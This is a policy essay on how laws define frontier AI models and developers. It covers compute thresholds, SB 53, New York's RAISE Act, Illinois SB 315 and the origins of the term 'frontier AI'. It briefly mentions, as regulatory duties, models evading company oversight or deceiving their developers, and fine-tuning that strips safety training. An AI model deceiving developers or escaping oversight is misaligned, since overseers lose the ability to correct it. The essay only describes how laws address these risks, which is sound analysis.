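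In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Maldonado proposes defining frontier models by their capabilities and having a federal body keep the definition up to date. Sexton would similarly give the federal government the authority to define the relevant capabilities, with advice from CAISI (the government's testing centre) and the international network of AI safety institutes. Until Congress acts, he wants the states to align their rules. The main advantage of a capability test over a compute threshold is that it doesn't become outdated when developers find more efficient ways to train models.

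Testing cannot give advance notice, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The federal body would therefore still need something like a compute threshold to decide who has to prepare for testing, and that threshold would also need regular adjustment.

The body would also have to choose between defining frontier models by a fixed level of capability and defining them by comparison with the leading models. Sexton calls frontier models the most advanced "at a given time" and lists seven, including DeepSeek V4. Epoch estimates that the Pro version of V4 is below both compute thresholds, which supports his view that compute alone is a poor definition. But if his federal body updated its list by picking the most advanced models, the list would have the same fault as a line tied to the leaders. To keep dangerous models in the class, the body would have to specify particular abilities,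 such as building exploits without expert help, and how well a model must perform at them. It should lower that standard only if a weaker ability turned out to be dangerous, and raise it only if defences improved.

Ball raises a problem that none of these remedies solves. Developers already update their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, so it may become unclear which model a threshold applies to. He would rather regulate companies than models.

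### Who may redraw the line

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council can object, but they don't have to pass a new law. The Commission may also add to the benchmarks and indicators it uses to assess models.

The article gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could justify a change. For a regulator worried about danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make smaller training runs more capable. More efficient hardware, however, lets more companies exceed the threshold, which is usually the argument for raising it. Under the article, thresholds should also reflect the state of the art, which favours raising the number as the leading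 developers advance. The Commission can correct a threshold that is too high or too low, but the wording encourages a relative definition.

California's SB 53 has a weaker mechanism. The state's Department of Technology reassesses the definitions each year and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. Sexton notes that California and New York also lack the EU's explicit power to designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Under SB 53's definition, a California official who finds a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations can only recommend that the legislature change the law.

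The United States has no federal law of this kind yet. If Congress passed one, it could let an agency set the number, but the agency would have to follow the usual procedure for federal rules. It would publish a proposal, collect and answer public comments, publish the final rule, and then usually wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* reports that the steps up to publication take from several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds months. If the whole process took two years and efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold in that time.

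An agency can speed up rulemaking by skipping some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule.

Courts have been a bigger obstacle since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under the earlier doctrine of Chevron deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

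*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motors". A federal statute defined the term but left some cases unclear, and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that it included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors over 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's reading because it found the statute ambiguous and the reading reasonable. Today a court would probably choose the better of the two readings, unless it found that Congress had authorised the department to define the term.

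A federal version of SB 1047's May 2024 text would be open to the same kind of lawsuit. It would cover models that perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and an agency might determine that 4 × 10^24 operations are enough to reach that performance in 2027. If Congress had not expressly authorised the agency to set that number, a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations could argue that the agency had misread the law. Congress can prevent this by clearly authorising the agency to define the term and update the definition. But the power to update the amount of compute may not include the power to replace compute with another measure.

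Giving the agency very broad discretion carries a different legal risk. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that requires an agency to define frontier models by whatever "technical conditions" it thinks fit. The agency uses compute for ten years, then adds a capability test after somebody invents a kind of AI that needs very little compute. A court might hold that Congress never clearly approved this expansion. Maldonado's federal body would face the same problem unless its founding statute expressly required it to define frontier models by capability.

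The export controls on supercomputers show why the power to switch measures matters. The rules set a threshold for speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the Clinton administration kept raising it to protect American manufacturers. Eventually MTOPS itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, according to *Legal Considerations*, "ineffective at best".

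By then, no MTOPS threshold would have separated the sensitive computers from the ordinary ones. Training compute could also stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones if developers get more of their models' ability from distillation or from longer reasoning during use. An agency that may adjust only the FLOP threshold would then have to either set it so low that it covers hundreds of harmless models or set it so high that it misses the dangerous ones.

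## Which firms are covered

Compute thresholds classify models, not the companies that have to write the reports and pay the fines. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models at length in 2023, but placed the duties on "frontier AI developers" without specifying which companies that term covers. The developer is usually the company that trained the model. But one company may train a model, a second may fine-tune it and a third may sell access to it, and the 2023 definition doesn't settle which of them has to test it for dangerous capabilities.

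### Volunteers

Governments first dealt with this by inviting companies to make promises. In July 2023 the White House obtained safety commitments from seven of them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies with little in common signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Samsung and Mistral, along with a state-funded research institute in Abu Dhabi and Inflection AI, most of whose staff Microsoft had hired two months earlier. Zhipu, now called Z.ai and the developer of GLM-5.3, also signed, but DeepSeek did not.

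The UK government then planned to legislate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cites media reports that a planned AI bill would make the voluntary commitments binding. The institute advised limiting the bill to well-resourced developers at first. It also called "frontier AI" poorly defined and said it used the term only because the government and the companies did. A year after promising the bill, ministers had not introduced it. They would have needed a better test for which firms to cover than the list of signatories, because a law binding only those companies would have rewarded companies that had not signed.

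### The tests in three US states

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

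Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must summarise the results for each new model. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

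New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Maldonado reports that the original version had a $100 million floor for the cost of training compute and covered distilled models, and that the amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. Dropping distilled models narrowed the law, but dropping the floor widened it, since a training run just above the compute threshold might cost less than $100 million.

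The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state requires one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
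| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the stricter duties | Above $500 million, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

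Under all three laws, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. All of an affiliate's revenue counts toward the developer's total, whatever the affiliate sells. An AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began a big enough training run. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. That seems wrong for an ordinary minority shareholder, who doesn't control the company. But SB 53 does not define control, and a cloud provider with a third of the shares and a veto over big decisions would be harder to classify.

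The laws differ in how they pool affiliates' compute. If two companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, they would probably count as one developer in New York and Illinois, which define a "person" to include a group acting in concert. SB 53 has no such definition, so each company could argue that it fell short of 10^26.

The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it can also lag behind a company's growth. A developer that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become "large" until January 2028.

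### SB 53 applied to nine developers

The table applies California's test for a large frontier developer to eight companies and one hypothetical laboratory. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except Kimi K2's, which comes from the standard formula.

| Developer | More than 10^26 operations? | More than $500 million? | Result | Missing fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes (GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10^26) | Yes | Covered | None |
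| xAI | Yes (Grok 4, 5 × 10^26) | Yes, with affiliates | Covered | None |
| Anthropic | No public figure | Yes | Covered, judging by its own conduct | Compute of its Claude models |
| Google | No public figure for recent models | Yes | Impossible to tell, but very likely | Compute of recent Gemini models |
| Meta | Not with Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Yes | Impossible to tell | Compute of later models |
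| Amazon | No public figure | Yes | Impossible to tell | Compute of its largest model |
| Mistral | No public figure | Unclear | Impossible to tell | Compute and revenue |
| Moonshot | Not with Kimi K2 (3 × 10^24) | Unclear | Impossible to tell | Compute of later models, and revenue |
| Laboratory with $3 billion in funding and no sales | Assume yes | No | Not covered by the stricter duties | Whether a company with revenue controls it |

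xAI passes the revenue test easily because it merged in 2025 with the social network X, whose sales count too. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. That is good evidence that it considers itself covered, though a company could also publish one voluntarily.

Revenue is easy to find for the biggest companies, so the missing fact is nearly always compute. California's Department of Technology is supposed to favour definitions that outsiders can verify when it reviews them each year. The current definition does badly on that criterion, because journalists and competitors can't determine even Google's status from published figures.

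Registration in New York may soon help clarify which firms are covered. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register. But Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company.

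The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. If Google or Amazon is on it, the public will know that the company considers itself covered. If Mistral is missing, it may be below a threshold or may not have filed. The specific fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company that meets the revenue test. Larger penalties may also apply. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November.

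### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

All three laws count a model's original training run and any later fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. The California and New York laws cover a company only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model.

Suppose a medical software company downloads an open-weight model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The result is a frontier model, but the medical company is not a frontier developer under California or New York law. That seems sensible, because the company contributed about 1/20,000 of the training computation.

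The condition works less well when both companies do a lot of the training. DeepSeek used about 9.4 × 10^24 operations to pre-train V4-Pro. If another company added 9.5 × 10^25, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26, enough for a frontier model, but neither company would have used 10^26 operations itself. On the most natural reading of the California and New York laws, there would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody would have to report on it. Few companies would do this today, because the extra training would cost around $67 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

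The result might differ in Illinois. Its law covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such models, and those specifications include the original training run. A court could decide that DeepSeek's computing operations count toward the second company's total, so the law covers that company. If fine-tuning counts as training, the same reading would cover the medical company. But a court could also read "using" to mean only the compute that a company uses itself, and the result would then be the same as in the other two states.

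SB 1047 would have avoided this uncertainty with a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuners. None of the three laws has one, though there is a good case for it. Fine-tuning with little compute can make a model much more dangerous by removing its safety training or teaching it more virology. But a very low threshold would cover thousands of businesses that adapt models for customer service.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written at the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest separating paperwork duties from rules meant to prevent particular risks. One set of paperwork could cover several similar models, but the rules might still have to extend to modified and distilled versions. The medical company would then not have to write a framework, but it could still have to keep a safeguard against helping with weapons.

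### A foreign developer whose model people only download

A company in Asia with $1 billion in revenue and no American office would be a large frontier developer under all three laws if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, because none of them limits the revenue test to sales in the state or even in the United States. Posting the model's parameters online would count as deploying it, since all three laws define "deploy" broadly enough to include publishing a model for others to copy.

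New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A single download in Brooklyn might be enough to bring a model under the law. In theory, the company would then have to register, publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

New York may struggle to enforce the law against a foreign developer. A New York court would first need jurisdiction over the company, whose only link to the state may be a file that anyone in the world can download. Even if the attorney general won, the company might have no American assets from which to collect a penalty. The state could easily take an American cloud provider that hosts the model to court, but the provider has no duties as the model's developer because it didn't train it.

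The laws are easier to enforce against a foreign company that sells access to New Yorkers, because it has customers and payments there. They therefore work better against a developer that keeps its model on its own servers than against one that gives it away, although a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once it has been given away. Government laboratories may fall outside the New York and Illinois laws, since both define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. The Abu Dhabi institute that signed the Seoul commitments could make that argument.

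So far this problem is mostly hypothetical. The open-weight models with usable public figures for training compute, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so their developers would not be covered even if they were based in San Francisco.

### A model that nobody outside the company uses

A developer can be covered without releasing a model, because the test depends on training. If OpenAI trained a model only to automate its own research, its framework would have to explain how the company manages the risks of using the model internally, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI would also have to send California a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

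The public would learn much less. A company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means giving outsiders access for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws. Theft of an internal model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could have its most capable model stolen without having to report the theft as one.

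The laboratory with $3 billion and no sales has even fewer duties. As long as it remains below the revenue threshold, it needs no framework and sends no summaries. It has to report an incident only after somebody is hurt, a catastrophe does great damage, or the model deceives its developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Yet at $70 million for 10^26 operations, it could afford many training runs above the threshold. The revenue test works worst for this kind of laboratory, because a company that keeps its model to itself has nothing to sell. (If it used the model to make money on the financial markets, it might eventually earn enough to qualify.)

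### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose using features of the company to decide who is covered, which they call entity-based regulation. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research and development for AI models with broad abilities comparable to human reasoning. A carmaker that spent that much on self-driving software would probably not be covered.

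Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that a company's budget is easier to define than a model's compute. Lawmakers writing a compute rule have to decide whether a failed training run counts and how to treat models that keep learning after release. A harder question arises if a covered model invents a more efficient design and the company uses it to train a powerful model with little compute. Lawmakers must then decide whether the new model is covered because the old one was. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think these questions are unanswerable, but they expect states to answer them differently, as Illinois may already have done with fine-tuning.

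They also argue that some of the danger isn't in any single model. A spy could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep models secure. One model may be a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model in the same company has the knowledge but not the skill. Together, the two models could be riskier than either alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law often regulates as companies. A bank that fails to manage its risks can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. The comparison with banks fits a chatbot on the developer's own servers, which the company can change every week, but an open-weight model is more like the pill because the developer can't change copies that others have downloaded.

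The state laws already regulate companies in part, as well as their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which one large model brings a company under the law, which then regulates the company's wider conduct. SB 53 combines a model test with a revenue test, and some of its duties concern the company's governance and its treatment of whistleblowers. But the framework it requires has to cover only frontier models. If OpenAI used 10^25 operations to distill a small, capable model, it might not have to issue a transparency report for it. Under the approach Ball outlined in his earlier paper on private governance, regulation could cover every model the company develops.

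A spending test would also cover the laboratory with no sales if it spent over $1 billion a year, but it would drop a company with $600 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget. The table would be no easier to fill in, because private companies rarely publish what they spend on AI research. The companies themselves, however, would know in advance whether they were covered, without having to predict any model's compute.

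A company could try to evade the test by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to look past such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They also count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a sudden reorganisation at one would be easy to notice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a small company could build something dangerous. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for DeepSeek's R1, which matched Grok 3, would have cost about $2.5 million. Research and staff cost far more, but a company could plausibly train such a model without spending close to $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate serious risks from behind the frontier. They suggest a second set of company rules if only a few firms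 are involved, and heavy investment in society's defences if there are many.

Ball and Ramakrishnan still want special rules for the leading firms, because those firms' models will show new dangers first. That is a good argument for entity-based rules, but not for having only those. In July 2025 they wrote about dangerous abilities that might spread, and GLM-5.3 suggests that hacking ability already has.

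The opposite objection is that a company test covers a large firm's harmless models along with its dangerous ones. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, partly because they think the special challenges come from the models rather than "their creators (who vary considerably)". How much this matters depends on what the law requires of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find. A harmless translation model would add little to such a report. If the law instead required a licence or an outside audit for every model, covering all of a company's products would be wasteful.

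### Small developers and large ones

Supporters of a narrow category say it protects small developers. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compliance has large fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. If writing a framework, assessing the risks and paying for an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.005% of revenue for a company that earns $100 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million and 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly expect a high spending threshold to reduce the pressure toward market concentration.

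The opposing view is that special rules for the frontier entrench the companies already there. Jeremy Howard made a version of this argument against the 2023 licensing proposals. Defining the category narrowly does not resolve his objection, because it only protects small companies that do things like build chatbots on other people's models. A small company that wants to compete with OpenAI has to train a frontier model, and under a licensing law it might need permission before it had earned anything.

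The state laws are much less likely to have this effect. Nobody needs approval to train a first frontier model, and the stricter duties don't begin until the company and its affiliates have had $500 million in revenue in a year. Incumbents may still have some advantage. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law requires newcomers to adopt a practice that their largest rivals designed. New York will also charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running its law, without specifying what the shares are based on. Equal shares would burden the smallest company in the group most. But these costs are modest for a business with $500 million in revenue, and they are unlikely to decide who can compete.

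SB 53's revenue test exempts smaller companies at the frontier from most of the law, however capable their models are. The legislature acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Arnold and Bernardo propose giving small developers lighter duties, for example requiring them to report but not to run the same evaluations as large developers. SB 53 already imposes some lighter duties on small developers, but it has no penalties for those that ignore them.

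Lawmakers could also adopt Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of applying the stricter duties to any firm that meets either of two thresholds, such as $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. This would cover a laboratory that spends $1 billion on research but sells nothing, and it would exempt nearly every start-up. It would not cover a company that trains a dangerous model for a few million dollars. Covering that company would require a test based on what the model can do.

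## Whether the term was coined to steer regulation

In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published the agenda for the summit's first day and promised to seek a global consensus on the risks of frontier AI. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, objected on social media that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, quotes him in her blog post *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023) as writing that the term "was coined by Open AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary".

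Stilgoe did not explain what OpenAI would have gained from coining the term. The stronger charge is that the company and its allies chose it to keep regulators focused on hypothetical future models instead of existing products. Old newspapers and research papers can show who used the phrase first, and the policy documents of 2023 show who turned it into a regulatory category, but motives are much harder to establish from published texts.

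### Uses before 2023

Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence". Most of the results from 2006 onwards called AI the next, new or final frontier of something. The phrase itself began to appear around 2018, often in Chinese sources and with a fairly neutral meaning. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that a Chinese minister wanted to train experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". This case is doubtful because "frontier" may describe the science issues rather than the AI. *CIO Magazine* used the phrase more clearly that April, when it wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

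Nerlich searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, and found only nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest article in each group dates from 2019 and has Chinese authors; one is about medicine and the other about finance. The finance article's "frontier" technologies include expert systems, which companies were already using in the 1980s, so "frontier" there can't have meant only the most advanced models of the day. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has a much older example of "frontier technology", from a 1955 American magazine article about guided missiles.

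At least one early use was closer to the concerns of 2023. In *Frontier AI* (2018), the technology investor Matt Turck asked how near researchers were to building AI that could think like a human, and mentioned the possibility of superhuman AI with "unpredictable, uncontrollable consequences". He connected the phrase with speculative risks five years before the summit, though he did not use it as a category for regulation.

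Nerlich's search terms would have missed "frontier model", which researchers at AI companies were using by February 2022. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, notes that AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, was once "a frontier model in terms of computational consumption". A graduate student had trained AlexNet on a desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. Nobody thought it threatened public safety, so "frontier" must have meant that the model used an unusually large amount of computation for its time. The paper also mentions "frontier generative models like GPT-3" when comparing the cost of training them with that of large scientific projects.

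The same paper warned that harmful abilities might appear suddenly as models grew and recommended that governments explore regulation, but it called the models "large generative models". Part of the case for frontier AI regulation was therefore in print more than a year before Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" to define what governments should regulate.

Anthropic's founders may have brought the expression with them from OpenAI, but other people had used "frontier AI" years earlier. Stilgoe's claim that OpenAI coined the term is therefore wrong if taken literally. He has a better case if he meant that OpenAI turned an existing phrase into a regulatory term.

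### From description to regulatory category

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who later co-wrote the 2026 report by Qiao and colleagues, asked Stilgoe for a source. He said the first proper definition he could find was in the July 2023 paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", though he understood the term had been in use earlier.

He had missed one definition. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, whose lead author worked at Google DeepMind, had defined "frontier model" in May. The wording then changed several times before the summit:

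| Date in 2023 | Who | How they described frontier models or frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | By comparison with the most capable existing models |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | Capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| 10 July | Three of the July authors, in a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI | Capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
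| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | Models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| September | UK taskforce | Capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| October | UK government's summit paper | Models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

The May paper used its definition to identify the models developers should test most carefully. Anderljung and colleagues used theirs to propose a separate class of models for regulation, and introduced it with the words "what we term 'frontier AI'". They claimed the definition as their own, but not necessarily the phrase.

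Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that most of the July authors came from outside OpenAI. Four of the 24 listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth worked on the paper while a contractor for the company. But OpenAI's role was larger than these numbers suggest. The paper singles out three authors for significant contributions that included writing and research, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung. OpenAI also published the paper on its website.

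Some of the people involved would have been unlikely participants in a scheme to protect OpenAI. Sara Hooker, one of the paper's 24 authors, later became a leading critic of compute thresholds. Jeremy Howard gave feedback on the paper and soon published a long attack on its licensing proposals.

Other organisations, not all of them companies, quickly adopted the term. On 20 July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responded to a White House request for information. *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023) gave advice on "frontier" systems, which it described as at the frontier of both capabilities and risks. Anderljung and Tim Fist, another of the July authors, both had positions at CNAS, so the term was spreading partly through the authors' own workplaces.

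Six days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. They announced that they would set up its charter, governance and funding, appoint an advisory board, and consult governments and civil society in the following weeks. They had already chosen the name and a definition before this consultation. The Forum's original definition had no danger test, even though OpenAI had published the July paper three weeks earlier. If OpenAI was promoting a particular regulatory definition, it did not insist that its own industry body use it.

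### The UK government's two definitions

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce, saying the new name reflected the team's focus. A government speaker at Chatham House had already used the phrase soon after Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June, saying that it would deal with "the complex challenges posed by frontier AI". That speech may have come before the July paper.

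The September definition almost certainly came from the July authors. It used the phrase "severely threaten public safety and global security", which appears in the blog post of 10 July but not in the paper's abstract. Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, all from the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the post. None of them worked at OpenAI, although two OpenAI employees had played a large part in writing the paper it summarised.

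The October definition's wording is closer to an industry source. The UK government replaced the danger test with a comparison to "today's most advanced models", much as the Frontier Model Forum had done. The resemblance doesn't prove that officials copied the Forum, since the May paper had also compared models with each other, but it is better evidence of industry influence than the September wording.

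If officials did borrow the Forum's definition, they made an important change by replacing "exceed" with "match or exceed". Taken literally, the Forum's wording excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced existing models. The government's wording includes the most advanced ones, and its summit paper lists the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. A company that wanted regulators to look only at future models would have had reason to prefer the Forum's wording.

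The record therefore supports a narrower version of Stilgoe's claim. OpenAI employees helped turn "frontier AI" into a regulatory category, and the company helped popularise the term. But others contributed too, and the wording the government adopted in September came from researchers at a think tank.

### What other critics said about the term

Two other critiques of the Bletchley summit object to its focus on frontier AI without claiming that OpenAI coined the term. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger write of "so-called 'frontier AI'", which they take to mean systems "not yet in deployment". That reading was reasonable in September 2023, because the July authors thought no deployed model was dangerous enough to meet their definition. It doesn't fit the October definition, which covered models that millions of people were already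 using.

Vallor and Luger's main complaint is about which experts the government asked for advice. The taskforce wanted to hire technical experts at "start-up speed", but Vallor and Luger argue that engineers alone cannot decide which harms are significant or whose values an AI system should follow. They cite car designers who tested seatbelts on dummies modelled on the average man, which left women at greater risk. Their complaint would apply equally if the taskforce had kept its old name.

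In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology says only that "frontier model" had recently "gained traction", and he quotes the July paper for its meaning. He calls a safe frontier model "an oxymoron". He argues that software becomes unsafe when it is so complex and flexible that nobody understands what it should and should not do. In his view, a licence would not fix this but would help companies keep their products secret.

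Dobbe suspects that someone was steering policy. He cites Politico's reporting that billionaire-funded policy fellows had promoted a focus on existential risk inside the British and American governments. He also accuses OpenAI of publicly asking for regulation while privately lobbying against it. These allegations differ, because a philanthropist worried about human extinction may want different laws from a company worried about its profits. Neither allegation shows why anyone chose the word "frontier".

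### The evidence about intent

"Frontier AI Regulation," the July paper, asked governments to regulate frontier AI, so nobody disputes that it was meant to influence regulation. The dispute is over whether it was meant to protect the public, as it said, or the leading companies. A leading company could have hoped that rules for future models would not apply to its current products, or that a licensing system would be too expensive for its smaller rivals.

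The suspicion about current products has some support. According to the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation", rules based on its definition would not have covered OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. The paper also avoids the term "general-purpose AI", which a footnote explains as a way to prevent confusion with the EU's AI Act, then in draft. That is plausible, but "general-purpose AI" covered more models and was already part of a proposed binding law, so a company that disliked that law would have had its own reason to talk about something else.

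The rest of the paper fits this suspicion poorly. It says that governments should "urgently" address the risks of current AI systems. It also says that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough for frontier models, and probably isn't enough for "today's state-of-the-art foundation models in general". It recommends risk assessments and outside scrutiny for existing models as well as future ones. An author who wanted to keep regulators away from GPT-4 would have had good reason to leave these passages out. A critic could answer that politicians were more likely to remember the title than the caveats, but that would be evidence of the paper's effect rather than of why it was written.

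Defenders also cite the paper's call for binding rules, assuming that a self-interested company would oppose them. But a company that is already ahead may benefit from licensing, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models.

The paper's treatment of this risk is more helpful to the defence, because it proposes safeguards that anyone trying to use licences to shut out competitors would hardly want. It warns that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may develop rules "biased towards pro-industry positions, to the detriment of society". It also says that licensing could centralise power and that governments should combat any advantage regulation gives to incumbents. Its suggestions include subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, and a waiting period before former regulators can work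 for the companies they regulated.

However, such warnings were easy to include, and governments could adopt the definition without the safeguards. The paper advised governments to seek detailed input from academia and civil society before implementing any of its proposals. The UK taskforce adopted nearly the same definition about two months after the paper appeared.

The paper is also unreliable evidence of what OpenAI itself wanted. It states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer, so neither critics nor defenders can treat it as a statement of company plans or policy. An author's job is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it doesn't establish a motive. Similarly, Stilgoe helped lead a £31 million programme on responsible AI, which gave him a professional interest in the debate but doesn't make his criticism insincere.

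There is a little evidence about why people liked the word. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* was written for people trying to influence AI policy, and it openly compares terms by how audiences will react to them. It reports that "frontier" is generally well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. The writer assumes that the word's positive connotations partly explain the name of the Frontier Model Forum, but does not claim to have heard this from anyone involved. The post also warns that people who use the term might seem more sympathetic to industry, which would make it a poor way to hide an industry campaign.

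Not everyone in the field settled on the term. Microsoft, one of the Forum's founders, had used "highly capable foundation model" in a policy document in May. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that Elizabeth Seger and others also preferred that phrase, because they feared that "frontier AI" would miss dangerous models behind the frontier. A comment under the post on terminology quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, regretting that the company had "chosen to double down on the term AGI", or artificial general intelligence. OpenAI evidently cared about terminology, but Sutskever associated the company with "AGI" rather than "frontier AI".

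These documents make a coordinated plan look less likely, but they can't rule out that some people at OpenAI welcomed the term because it served the company's interests. Drafts, emails or testimony from the people who chose it might settle the question, but neither Stilgoe's comment nor Dobbe's article includes any.

### Who set the summit's agenda

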